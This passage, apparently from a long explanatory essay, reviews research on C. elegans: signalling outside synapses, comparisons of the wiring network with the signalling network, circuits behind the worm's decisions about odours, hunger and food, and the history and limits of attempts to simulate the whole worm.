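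The team then searched all their data and found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably non-connected in the mutants. One pair is M3L, a neuron in the pharynx, and the sensory neuron URYVL. They have no synapse or gap junction between them, but M3L makes two peptides for which URYVL has receptors. Another pair is the left and right AVD neurons, which are part of Chalfie's touch circuit and have little or no wiring between them. Responses in the 53 pairs were about as fast as those in the rest of the atlas, which was surprising because biologists had mostly thought of peptides as slow signals.

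These 53 pairs are candidates for signalling purely outside synapses, and they are few compared with the 1,310 functional connections. The count is probably too low, because the search missed any pair that communicates by both wired and wireless routes, and any pair without enough data for a firm conclusion in both kinds of worm. Even so, 53 is far below the roughly 31,000 possible short-range peptide links.

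Randi and colleagues also took up Yemini and Zimmer's question, trying to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly. The wiring-based simulation did better, though still fairly poorly, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best. This last simulation did much better still when it drove only six neurons, but the researchers picked those six because they gave the best match, so some of the improvement comes from fitting the data.

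Even this atlas is an average over worms that don't all behave alike. Most neuron pairs responded on some trials but not others, and sometimes even the sign of the response changed. The added genes also made the worms sluggish. They moved at an average of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for normal worms, and their neural signals might be different too.

### Groups and hubs

Even if the wiring is a poor guide to individual pairs of neurons, it might still show the brain's broader organisation, such as which neurons work together and which are most influential. Network scientists often assume that it does. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024, published in PRX Life in 2025), Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested that assumption on 188 neurons in the head. They treated the connectome as one network and the functional connections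 from the atlas as another, then used a statistical method to sort each network into modules, groups of neurons with similar patterns of connection.

| Feature | Wiring network | Signalling network |
|---|---|---|
| Connections among the 188 neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Share of all possible connections | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Modules | 20 | 6 |
| Left and right twins, chance of sharing a module | 38 times that of being in different ones | Twice that of being in different ones |
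| Types of neuron among the hubs | Mostly interneurons | Sensory, motor and interneurons, fairly evenly |

The two sets of modules hardly matched, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The exception was the pharynx, whose neurons formed their own module in both networks, as expected because the pharynx is nearly isolated on the map.

The two networks also had mostly different hubs. In each network, the best-connected neurons were densely linked to one another, forming what network scientists call a rich club. Only two neurons belonged to both clubs, AVEL and AVER, which help drive the worm backwards. Across all the neurons, the correlation between the number of connections in one network and in the other was just 0.22. Connections on the map tend to run from sensory neurons to interneurons to motor neurons, but the signalling network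 showed no clear tendency of this kind.

Some of the difference could come from gaps in the data. A third of the pairs in the head were not measured, and the signalling network counts these, and all pairs with unclear evidence, as unconnected. Neurons that the team measured more often also had more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71), but Dvali and colleagues found that the signalling hubs had more connections than frequent measurement could explain. The mismatch in modules also persisted when they loosened or tightened the criteria to give both networks the same density.

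I think this is good evidence against inferring what a neuron does from its place in the wiring network alone, but weaker evidence that signals travel outside the wiring. In the toy circuit, every signal travels by synapse, yet the signalling network has a connection from A to C that the wiring network lacks. With 188 neurons and many indirect routes, the two networks could look very different even if no neuron released a peptide.

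### Combining the wiring with recordings

The wiring might still account for the measured responses if the strength of each connection were known. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024) tested this in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* with a connectome-constrained model, in which one neuron can directly influence another only where the connectome shows a connection.

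Their model is a noisy linear dynamical system. At each moment, the activity of every neuron is a weighted sum of the activities a moment earlier, plus any stimulation and random noise. The weights form a table, like W in the toy circuit, and the entry for any pair of neurons without a synapse is fixed at zero. The researchers fitted the other weights to part of the recordings from the Princeton atlas instead of deriving them from synapse counts.

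Then they stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those measured in worms they had left out of the fitting. The model's predictions matched the measured responses 92 per cent as well as the measured responses matched one another. The model also predicted the responses of neurons with no direct connection to the stimulated one, by passing signals through the neurons in between.

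The researchers also fitted the same kind of model to scrambled connectomes with equally few connections. These models did much worse, so not just any sparse network can be tuned to match the data as well. This control is the best evidence so far that who connects to whom in the worm matters for how signals spread. Adding connections beyond those in the real connectome did not improve the predictions. Mi, Xu and colleagues had earlier found something similar on a smaller question in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (2022). Constraining their model with the connectome made it better at predicting the activity of neurons they had hidden from it.

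The main difference between Randi's and Creamer's studies, both of which Leifer worked on, is how their models got the strengths and signs of the connections. Randi's team had to guess them from the anatomy, while Creamer's model learned them from recordings of living worms. The results seem to contradict each other, but the map can be a poor source of connection strengths and still be a good guide to which connections exist.

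This doesn't quite settle the matter, since Randi's team also fitted strengths and signs to their data and still got poor agreement. But they did so within a simulation that made simplifying assumptions, whereas Creamer's team fitted a different kind of model to the recordings. The teams also scored their models against different standards: Randi's R² uses a perfect match, which no model could achieve on noisy data, while Creamer's 92 per cent uses the best match the noise allows. The two scores can't be compared directly, and I don't know how much of the gap is due to the better model and how much to the easier scale.

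### What 92 per cent does not mean

The 92 per cent compares the model's accuracy with how well one group of worms predicts another, so it is not the share of the neurons' activity that the model predicts. Suppose the responses of two groups of worms correlate at 0.6 (an invented number). A model that did 92 per cent as well would correlate at about 0.55, leaving most of the variation in the responses unexplained. Some of that variation is noise in the instruments. Some is probably real, because worms differ in their wiring, their history and their state at the time, and a model of an average worm treats these differences as noise.

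The test is also narrow. It uses worms that can't move and covers only the seconds after a brief pulse to a single neuron. A model could pass it and still fail to produce crawling, feeding or learning. Because the model is linear, it also predicts that stimulating two neurons together has exactly the sum of their separate effects. Nobody has tested that prediction at this scale, and Randi and colleagues leave the measurement to future experiments. A linear model with constant input can settle into only one steady state, so it can't reproduce the two resting voltages of a neuron such as RMD.

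Good predictions also don't show that the fitted strengths are the real ones, because several sets of strengths may fit the same recordings. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the results could be a significant advance but that people can't tell from the model where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the worm that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

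The same problem makes it hard to say how much signalling happens outside synapses. Leifer thinks "most signaling is happening along the wires", and the model's success without extra connections supports this. But a model that contains only wires can sometimes reproduce the effect of a wireless signal by changing the strengths of its connections. If A affected C through a peptide, and the synapse from B to C did nothing, a wired model fitted only to the stimulation of A would give that synapse a strength of 0.8 and predict C correctly. Stimulating B would expose the mistake. The atlas helps because it covers so many neurons, but a third of the pairs are missing and many of the others have few repeats. Creamer said that wireless signalling might be very important for any individual connection even if it accounts for little of the total. He also said that differences between animals could lead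 the team to underestimate it, and data from more worms might reveal a larger role.

Connections are much harder to infer from recordings made without stimulating neurons directly. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, tried to infer which neurons influence which from 21 of Yemini's recordings of worms exposed to smells and tastes, without using a wiring diagram. They measured how often the method ranked a real connection above a pair with no connection, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The method scored 0.581 against the connectome, hardly better than plain correlation at 0.576, and 0.637 against the Princeton atlas. It had scored 0.83 on an artificial network of 20 neurons whose connections were known. The researchers acknowledge that it did not reproduce either map of the worm as a whole.

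The inferred influences matched the synaptic map best at short delays. Their match with the map of tyramine signals peaked at a longer delay, and their matches with the maps of the other monoamines peaked later still. Biologists would expect this order, and it suggests that passive recordings contain a mix of traces from several kinds of signal.

### Connections that change with the situation

Both the atlas and Creamer's model give each pair of neurons one fixed relationship, averaged over time, but there is good evidence that real relationships change. Leifer's group became interested in mapping signals partly because a worm in the middle of a turn does not back away from a touch as it normally would, and the group could not explain this from the connectome. According to the Simons Foundation, the atlas showed that a neuron in the turning circuit and one in the touch circuit are linked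 by inhibition, with no direct synapse between them.

Atanas and colleagues found that 20 to 30 per cent of the worm's neurons changed how their activity related to behaviour between the first and second halves of a single recording. Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025) cite this finding in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* to criticise connectome-constrained models like Creamer's, arguing that a model with fixed weights cannot account for adaptation or learning.

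An average can be misleading, as the toy circuit shows. Suppose that a modulator released when the worm is hungry weakens the B-to-C synapse from 0.8 to 0.2. Without feedback, A's effect on C is 0.4 in a fed worm and 0.1 in a hungry one. An experimenter who measured fed and hungry worms equally often and averaged the results would report 0.25, which is wrong for both.

Yezerets and colleagues let the relationships between neurons vary over time. Their model compresses the recorded activity into ten underlying signals, then describes how these signals change using a mixture of ten fixed patterns of interaction. The proportions of the mixture can shift at every time step. Several patterns can be active at once, so the model can represent a worm adapting to a change in oxygen while it crawls. Earlier models of this type usually put the whole brain in one state at a time and switched abruptly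 between states.

With this method they found that neurons whose activity looks similar during two behaviours can have different relationships with the rest of the network. The interneurons AVFR, RIS and RIGL, for example, seemed to change roles depending on whether sensory or motor signals influenced them more strongly. Even when the same worm repeated a behaviour, the patterns differed somewhat.

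The model reproduced the recordings fairly well, with R² between 0.70 and 0.87 for individual worms. These scores measure how well it reconstructs activity, which is easier than predicting the effects of an intervention. The connectome does not constrain the model's interactions, so they are statistical patterns in the activity and need not correspond to any synapse or peptide. A model this flexible may describe some ordinary variation as a change in connections.

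Creamer's model uses the real wiring and predicts the effects of stimulation, but its connections are fixed. Yezerets's model lets connections change from moment to moment, but nobody has tested it by switching neurons on. Leifer told The Transmitter that he would like to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger or arousal, and see how the pattern of signalling changes.

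## How does a worm with 302 neurons make decisions?

Worm biologists use "decision" to mean choosing one of several actions based on several inputs and the worm's internal state. A worm makes a decision in this sense if it crosses a harmful barrier to reach food when hungry but turns back when well fed. By contrast, a worm that backs away whenever something touches its head is showing a reflex. *Calcium dynamics regulating the timing of decision-making in C. elegans* (Tanimoto, Yamazoe-Umemoto et al., 2017) adds timing as another sign of a decision, because an animal takes longer to act when its information is weak.

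People disagree about whether this is the same thing as human judgement. Tanimoto and colleagues think the worm's process is analogous in principle to the way mammals accumulate evidence before they act. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) are more careful in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. Economists call a chooser rational if its choices are consistent with one another, whereas psychologists usually mean that it reasons logically. They point out that consistent choices are not evidence of reasoning.

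### Going forward or backing up

A crawling worm mostly moves forward, but now and then it backs up, turns and heads in a new direction. It does this less often while an attractive smell is getting stronger. On average this takes it towards the source, but nobody can predict individual reversals from the smell alone.

Gordus, Pokala and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, looked for the cause of this unpredictability in four pairs of neurons. AWC senses the odour, and AVA, one of the interneurons in Chalfie's touch circuit, drives backward movement. The wiring diagram has only one direct synapse from AWC to AVA, but many indirect routes through two other interneurons, AIB and RIM.

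The team held worms in a small chamber, passed the odour over their noses for a minute and filmed the neurons. AWC responded reliably. Worms react unpredictably even to odours 1,000 times stronger than the faintest they can detect, so a weak signal can't explain the unpredictability. AIB, RIM and AVA each switched between high activity (on) and low activity (off), spending little time in between, and they usually switched together. Of the eight possible combinations of on and off, only three lasted longer than ten seconds: all on, all off, and only AIB on.

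The response depended on which of these states the neurons were in when the odour arrived. If all three were on, most of them switched off within seconds, but a minority stayed on. If only AIB was on, it always switched off, and did so faster. This suggested that RIM and AVA, when active, interfered with AIB's response.

To test this, the researchers gave chosen neurons a fruit-fly protein that silences a cell when histamine is present. Worms don't use histamine as a transmitter, so adding it affects only the chosen cells. With RIM and AVA silenced, AIB responded quickly and reliably. The researchers then put tetanus toxin into RIM, which blocks its chemical synapses but should leave its gap junctions working. With the toxin in RIM, over 80 per cent of the neurons switched off rapidly when the odour arrived, and freely moving worms also responded more reliably.

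The wiring diagram includes RIM's synapses onto AIB, but nobody could tell from it that these synapses make the worm less predictable. Brembs (2015) notes in *watching a paradigm shift in neuroscience*, a blog post on the study, that most connections in this circuit run forward from the senses, yet the few that run back are responsible for the variability. Gordus and colleagues suggest the variability is useful because a worm that always responded the same way could get stuck in a dead end. Most of their recordings came from restrained worms exposed to a drug that mimics the transmitter acetylcholine, and in freely moving worms the "on" states were shorter.

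Similar feedback helps to explain why a turning worm ignores a touch. *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* attributes this to signals from RIV, SMB and SAA, neurons associated with turning. The signals block the response somewhere between the touch-sensing neurons and AVA. One likely place is SAA's synapses onto AIB and RIM, because SAA releases acetylcholine and both AIB and RIM have receptors through which acetylcholine inhibits them. RIM also has a receptor through which acetylcholine excites it, so the gene data alone aren't enough to tell whether the block happens there.

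### Crossing a barrier to reach food

In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) gave worms a choice between safety and food. They drew a ring, one centimetre across, of concentrated fructose, which can dry a worm out, and put two drops of diacetyl, a food odour, outside it. They then placed ten worms inside the ring and counted how many had left it after 15 minutes.

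About 30 per cent of worms crossed a ring of 2 molar fructose without an odour, compared with 80 per cent when the odour was present. At 3 molar, almost none crossed even with the odour. Fifteen minutes without food did not change this, but about half the worms crossed after an hour without food, and more crossed after five hours.

The neuron ASH senses the fructose and AWA senses the diacetyl. Both pass signals through interneurons that lead to RIM, which is connected to the neurons for forward and backward movement. The team therefore suspected that RIM influences the decision by releasing tyramine at its synapses onto those neurons. But worms without the tyramine receptor that works at the forward neurons behaved normally. Worms without a different tyramine receptor, TYRA-2, readily crossed the 3 molar ring when they could smell food. They still avoided the ring when there was no odour,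 so they could sense the danger.

Restoring TYRA-2 in ASH alone brought back normal behaviour. ASH makes synapses onto RIM, but RIM makes none onto ASH, so the tyramine must reach ASH by diffusion. It makes ASH more sensitive to the barrier, and a more active ASH excites RIM further. This loop gradually makes a well-fed worm more cautious. RIM also releases a neuropeptide, PDF-2, that acts on RIM itself, and worms without PDF-2 are as bold as those without TYRA-2.

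Hunger seems to work by reducing RIM's activity. When the researchers silenced RIM with histamine, about half the well-fed worms crossed the 3 molar ring, and an hour without food did not raise that proportion. Adding tyramine to the plate made hungry worms behave like fed ones again, unless they lacked TYRA-2. These results are strong evidence that an hour of hunger acts through this loop. Five hours of hunger must also involve something else, because it made even worms without TYRA-2 bolder. How hunger affects RIM is still uncertain.

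Ghosh's team also built a simulated worm with two sensory neurons, RIM and two motor neurons. They adjusted it by hand until it left the ring as often as well-fed worms did. When they inhibited RIM, the simulated worm reproduced the main effects of hunger, which they had not used to set the parameters. The model worked only if the tyramine signal, which the wiring diagram omits, built up and faded over minutes.

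Serotonin, another chemical that adjusts behaviour to food, slows worms down and makes them feed faster. *Neuroscience News' Feast or Forage* describes a circuit in which a few neurons keep a worm either roaming or staying to eat for long periods, but let it switch when conditions change. Serotonin also affects how worms respond to conflicting signals. Hungry worms avoid a pheromone called osas#9, but not when it is mixed with food extract. *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* reports that this change requires serotonin signalling.

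Illness can override hunger too. In a similar barrier test, with glycerol in place of fructose, hunger weakened ASH's response to the barrier and strengthened AWA's response to the food odour. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* reports that a gut infection cancels hunger's effect on the worm's choice without further changing either response. The infection acts through serotonin instead, so hunger and infection affect the same decision by different routes.

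### Deciding when to stop turning

Tanimoto and colleagues studied how worms escape from a repellent odour, 2-nonanone. Worms alternate between bouts of frequent turning and long straight runs. In 100 worms, 78.4 per cent of the runs began away from the odour. When worms look for salt, only about 59 per cent of their runs begin in the right direction. The worms escaping the odour turned an average of 5.2 times before each run, compared with 2.2 for worms looking for salt. They seem to try one direction after another until the smell gets weaker.

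To find out how they detect this, the team built a microscope that follows a crawling worm while a tube blows odour over it at a programmed concentration. ASH became active soon after the odour began to rise, and the worms turned more. The neuron AWB became active gradually as the odour fell, and the worms turned less. Switching AWB on with light reduced turning even without odour.

The calcium signal in AWB closely followed an equation called a leaky integrator:

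dX/dt = kI − X/τ

X is the neuron's activity, I is how fast the odour is falling, k sets how strongly the neuron responds, and τ sets how slowly the accumulated signal leaks away. The fitted values of τ were between about 20 and 28 seconds. If the odour falls at a steady rate, X rises towards kIτ, so it reaches a given threshold sooner when the odour falls faster.

Suppose the odour falls from 1 micromolar to zero, with k = 1, τ = 25 seconds and a threshold of 0.1 (the values of k and the threshold are invented). X crosses the threshold after about 5 seconds if the fall takes 45 seconds, about 11 seconds if it takes 90, and about 32 seconds if it takes 180. Real worms also took longer to reduce their turning when the odour fell more slowly.

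This delay helps the worm choose a good direction. A worm swings its head as it crawls, so the odour at its nose can drop for a moment even when it is heading the wrong way. In simulations by Tanimoto's team, a worm that started a run at any momentary drop chose worse directions than one that accumulated the signal.

In mammals, researchers usually attribute this kind of accumulation to loops of neurons that keep one another active. AWB doesn't seem to need a loop, because its response was essentially unchanged in mutants that could not release transmitters normally. The signal builds up as calcium enters through one type of channel. Blocking that channel with a drug or weakening it with a mutation greatly reduced the response.

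The contrast between a fast ASH and a slow AWB is not entirely clean. A leaky integrator also fits most of ASH's response, and by one statistical measure it fits better than a simple rate of change, but it misses the quick start that seems to trigger turning. The threshold is also an inference, and the researchers suggest that it might lie in AIZ, an interneuron that receives synapses from AWB.

### Choosing between foods

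Katzen and colleagues asked whether worms choose food as if they were maximising utility, economists' measure of how much a chooser values each option. Economists can test this by checking a chooser's choices for contradictions, without knowing what it values.

Suppose a shopper has $8. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the shopper buys two apples and three oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys three apples and two oranges. Each basket would have cost only $7 on the other day, so each day the shopper passed up the other basket even though it was $1 cheaper. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no consistent set of values explains both purchases. Economists call the rule against such contradictions the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.

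The worms chose between two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. The researchers clamped a worm's body in a small chip so that its head could swing between two streams, each carrying one kind, and recorded every swallow for 12 minutes. They treated swallows as money, so diluting a food raised its price because the worm got fewer bacteria per swallow.

Worms ate less of a food as its price rose, and they switched to the worse food when the better one became expensive enough. The team found no violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) across seven combinations of prices, but they calculated that a worm choosing at random would pass the same test 87 per cent of the time. They used fits to these choices to predict what worms would do in a stricter test with 11 combinations, which a random chooser would pass only 6 per cent of the time. The predicted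 choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time, but the team did not run the stricter test on real worms.

Each worm also faced only one combination of prices, so the seven results are averages over different worms. They show that worms as a group respond sensibly to price, but are much weaker evidence that any individual worm has consistent preferences. In earlier experiments on odours, worms' preferences were mostly consistent, with a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces some irrational choices to events within single sensory neurons.

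The team learned less about where, if anywhere, the worm's brain represents value. Giving worms experience of both foods strengthened their preference for the better one, and this learning seems to require dopamine. The experience also changed how the smell neuron AWC responded to the foods, but AWC's activity did not track the utility of the mixtures that the worms chose. An animal can also appear to weigh its options carefully while following a simple rule. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms devalue food that is hard to eat, roughly as economic models predict, and that a plausible mechanism is a difference in how often they leave each patch.

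### Recording a moving worm's whole head

*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings of most of the head neurons in more than 60 crawling worms. The first 14 worms yielded data from about 143 neurons each. A model fitted to each neuron predicts its activity from the worm's speed, head bending and feeding rate. In the paper, a neuron "encodes" a behaviour if its activity reliably goes with that behaviour.

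By this test, 58.6 per cent of the neurons encoded at least one behaviour, and about a third of those encoded more than one. The figure was 2.1 per cent in control worms whose neurons glowed without responding to calcium, so the worms' movement can't explain the result. Many neurons reflected the worm's recent behaviour as well as its current behaviour. The researchers could estimate from the activity at one moment how fast the worm had been moving up to 20 seconds earlier, but they could not predict how it would move next, so their recordings did not reveal a decision before the worm acted on it.

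Yezerets's team cited neurons that changed their encoding during a single recording as evidence against fixed connections. These neurons made up about 31 per cent of those that encoded behaviour, or about 18 per cent of all the neurons recorded. Some switched from one behaviour to another, while others gained, lost or slightly changed a link with behaviour. Neurons that changed at the same time were more likely to have synapses with one another, especially gap junctions.

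To see whether a change of state could cause this, the team heated the surface around the worm's head by 10°C for one second. The worms backed up more and ate less for minutes afterwards. About 35 per cent of the encoding neurons changed at the time of the heat, compared with 24 per cent in unheated worms. The heat therefore had an effect, but much of the change happens without any obvious trigger.

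Encoding is a correlation, so a neuron's activity might result from a movement rather than cause it. The team tested some neurons directly. Silencing certain neurons that encoded speed changed the worms' speed, and stimulating ASG, a sensory neuron that encoded backward movement, made worms back up. The team also found that neurons connected by synapses had more similar activity than unconnected ones, although Yemini's group had found no such relationship.

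### Modelling the switch between forward and backward

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, used the Atanas recordings to model how worms switch direction. They simulated 15 neurons, including AVA, AIB, RIM and the forward neuron AVB, and fed them the recorded activity of 112 others. Each simulated neuron has its own tendency to change, given by

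f(x) = −2(x + 0.8)(x − 0.1)(x − 1) + d

where x is its activity relative to its own average and d is a small adjustment for each neuron. With no input and d at zero, a neuron that starts above 0.1 rises to 1, and one that starts below 0.1 falls to −0.8. This gives it two stable levels, like the ones Gordus's team saw.

Gap junctions bring connected neurons closer to the same level of activity, while synapses raise or lower the receiving neuron's activity when the sender is active. Morrison and Young took gap junction strengths from the connectome and estimated synapse strengths and signs from 22 recordings, allowing synapses only where the connectome has them.

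The simulated neurons switched between forward and backward states much as the real ones did, with similar correlations between cells. But the recorded inputs make this match easier to achieve. In a living worm, the 15 neurons also send signals to many of the other 112, so their recordings already contain traces of which way the worm was going. The model also leaves out PVC, which drives forward movement in Chalfie's circuit, because the recordings did not include it.

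Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, wrote that no end-to-end model yet predicted the worm's movement and other behaviours from neural activity. They offered a framework for building one, linking 12 neurons to the worm's changing body shape as it moves forward, backward or turns. They also calculated which patterns of neural activity should steer a worm along a chosen path, but left testing this with light to future experiments.

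These models and circuit studies do not yet form a model of the whole worm. RIM makes the response to an odour less reliable through its chemical synapses, and it makes a well-fed worm more cautious through tyramine. Gordus's team did not study hunger, and Ghosh's simulated worm has no AIB or AVA. Combining the two accounts would require knowing how RIM's effects interact when a hungry worm smells something while backing up. The explanations are still useful because each led to a prediction about what would happen if researchers silenced a cell or removed a receptor, and the predictions largely held.

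### What might carry over to larger brains

Some features of these circuits probably exist in larger brains. Gordus and colleagues cite evidence that a person's ongoing brain activity helps predict whether they will notice a faint image, much as the state of AIB, RIM and AVA affects a worm's response to an odour. Ghosh and colleagues compare the signal from RIM to ASH with how higher regions of mammalian brains adjust the senses. They note that a system using chemicals related to tyramine helps direct hungry people's attention towards food.

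These similarities are in the general arrangement, and Ghosh's team say only that the worm's mechanisms "may be relevant in more complex nervous systems". The same chemical can also do different jobs in different animals, or in different cells of one animal. The safer lesson for larger brains is that the same input can lead to different choices depending on the brain's state, and that chemical signals and feedback help set that state.

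Other parts of human decision-making have no known counterpart in the worm. What a worm eats one day changes which food it prefers the next, but people can also choose a career for what it might bring in twenty years, or save for a child who hasn't been born. They can explain a choice in words, hear an objection and change their minds. Researchers can't learn how a brain does these things from the worm's circuits for smell, hunger or movement.

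## Why is there still no complete simulation of the worm?

Biologists can explain how hunger drives a worm to cross a barrier and how a fading smell ends a bout of turning, but nobody has combined explanations like these into a complete simulation of the worm. A few groups have been trying since the 1990s. In the argument from the worm, their failure is evidence of how hard brains are to copy. The strength of that evidence depends on why they failed.

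### What would count as success

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes. Matching outputs is not enough for emulation because many different sets of neural parameters can produce the same activity or behaviour, a property called degeneracy.

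In the toy circuit, A excites B with strength 0.5 and B excites C with strength 0.8. A model with the two strengths swapped still predicts A's effect on C correctly. The mistake shows up only when someone stimulates B directly, which raises C to 0.8 in the worm but to 0.5 in the model.

A complete model of the worm should predict how worms respond to interventions that the modellers did not use to fit it. Its predictions should stay accurate over time and hold for worms that supplied none of the data. Its accuracy should be judged against the two benchmarks that Creamer's team used, which are how well real worms predict one another and how well a model with scrambled wiring does.

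In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Boyden and 26 colleagues also propose that a single model should crawl, feed, lay eggs, defecate and perform the fixed movements of mating. They want several hundred simulated worms to differ from one another about as much as several hundred real ones do. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the few-minute recordings that researchers can make in large numbers.

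OpenWorm has adopted a similar standard. Its *DD010* (2026) requires every code change to pass checks on single cells, network activity, the whole animal's movement and the effects of interventions.

No model has passed a test like this. Creamer's model has passed only part of it, because it was tested on brief responses in worms that could not move.

### From the first plans to OpenWorm

In 1991 Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a physical model of how the worm crawls. More ambitious plans followed. OpenWorm's history of the field lists NemaSys, a University of Oregon project that set out in about 1997 to model the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. The project produced four papers on parts of the model. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project in Tokyo began at about the same time and ended after an initial report.

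In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released the Virtual *C. elegans*, which simulated the circuits that control movement and responded to virtual pokes on the head. The group had the wiring but not the electrical properties of the cells and connections. According to the Asterisk essay, they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke as a real one would. Because different sets of values can produce the same behavior (degeneracy), this is little evidence that the real worm uses the values they found.

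The essay traces OpenWorm to New Year's Day 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to simulate all 302 neurons. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had a team. Meanwhile, David Dalrymple started a project at MIT called Nemaload, planning to use optogenetics to disturb living worms' neurons many thousands of times and record the results. He wrote in 2011 that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still unsolved in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012. Leifer's group later showed that the idea was sound by doing something close to it, but their atlas did not appear until 2023.

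*OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described a simulation made of separate parts, so that anyone could replace one as better data arrived. The two main parts are c302, which models the neurons, and Sibernetic, which models a soft body moving through fluid or gel. The builders had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated others from related channels in other animals. As of 2025, signals ran only from the neurons to the body. The simulated worm could not sense its own movement, or smell something and turn towards it.

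OpenWorm's current documentation describes a model with 302 neurons and a body made of about 100,000 particles. In simulations lasting 15 milliseconds, the model begins to crawl with a speed, wavelength and frequency within 15 per cent of those of real worms. That is a very short time to judge crawling, because a real worm takes a second or more to pass one wave along its body. The project still lists giving the neurons the properties of their different cell types among its current priorities. OpenWorm (2026) sets out a roadmap from this model to a whole organism of 959 cells, but as of February 2026 the project had published only one of the roadmap's design documents.

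Other groups also built whole-body models. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected the 279-neuron wiring diagram to muscles and a body, and let forces on the body feed back to the neurons. They tested the model by injecting simulated currents into sensory neurons and interneurons and by pushing on the body, and it produced typical crawling movements. A later University of Washington dissertation, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combined the complete connectome with seven interchangeable modules for processes such as muscle movement. Its model moves forwards or backwards when given the matching stimulus.

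### BAAIWorm

Lei Ma's group in Beijing published BAAIWorm in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* presents it as a combined model of the worm's brain, body and surroundings. Unlike OpenWorm's model, it runs as a closed loop in which a smell changes neural activity, the neurons contract the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm smells next.

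The group modelled 136 neurons in detail, dividing each into pieces less than two micrometres long and using 14 types of ion channel. They checked the electrical behaviour of five of the modelled neurons against recordings from real cells and assigned values to the others according to their function. The simulated body has 96 muscles in a mesh of 3,341 tiny pyramids. The group simplified the physics of the surrounding fluid enough to run the body in real time, at 30 frames a second.

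Zanichelli and colleagues did not require each synapse to match its neuron's known transmitter. They adjusted the synapse strengths by computer until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Then they compared how strongly each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and the square root of 0.076 is about 0.28, so the model's correlation for a given pair was typically off by about that much. Because the adjustment aimed at this kind of match, the score mostly measures how well the adjustment worked, and is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to something new.

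The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive smell. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine brains and bodies, notes that experimenters had already seen real worms move this way. Removing the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons from the model made the network's activity break down, and the simulated worm moved forward poorly. This is weak evidence that the model works as the worm does, because a network tuned with all its parts in place would probably fail in the same way when some were removed, even if those parts were wrong. A better test would be to use the model to predict how silencing one neuron changes behaviour, and then silence the same neuron in a living worm.

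Simulations still leave out much of the worm. BAAIWorm includes about 45 per cent of the neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent. BAAIWorm also cannot learn, and its only behaviour is moving towards a smell. Like every other worm simulation the report reviews, it has no neuropeptides. In Ghosh's experiments, well-fed worms became bolder when they lost a single neuropeptide, so a model without any could not fully reproduce even their choice between food and safety.

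### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent models have mostly taken on a smaller part of the problem, as Morrison and Young's 15-neuron model does. Cohen and Dunkel sort the worm's movement into four states: forward, reverse, and turns to either side. In their model, the worm switches between these states at random, at rates estimated from real worms. The randomness stands in for things that nobody recorded, such as dopamine levels. The model can relate neural activity to movement without explaining why a worm switches states.

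Other researchers have moved worm models onto faster or more efficient hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes running them on Loihi 2, Intel's brain-inspired chip. It lists memory, speed, energy use and incomplete knowledge of the biology among the barriers to large-scale simulation of nervous systems. For the worm, only the incomplete knowledge is a serious barrier. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that ordinary consumer computers easily have enough memory and processing power to simulate the worm.

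### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

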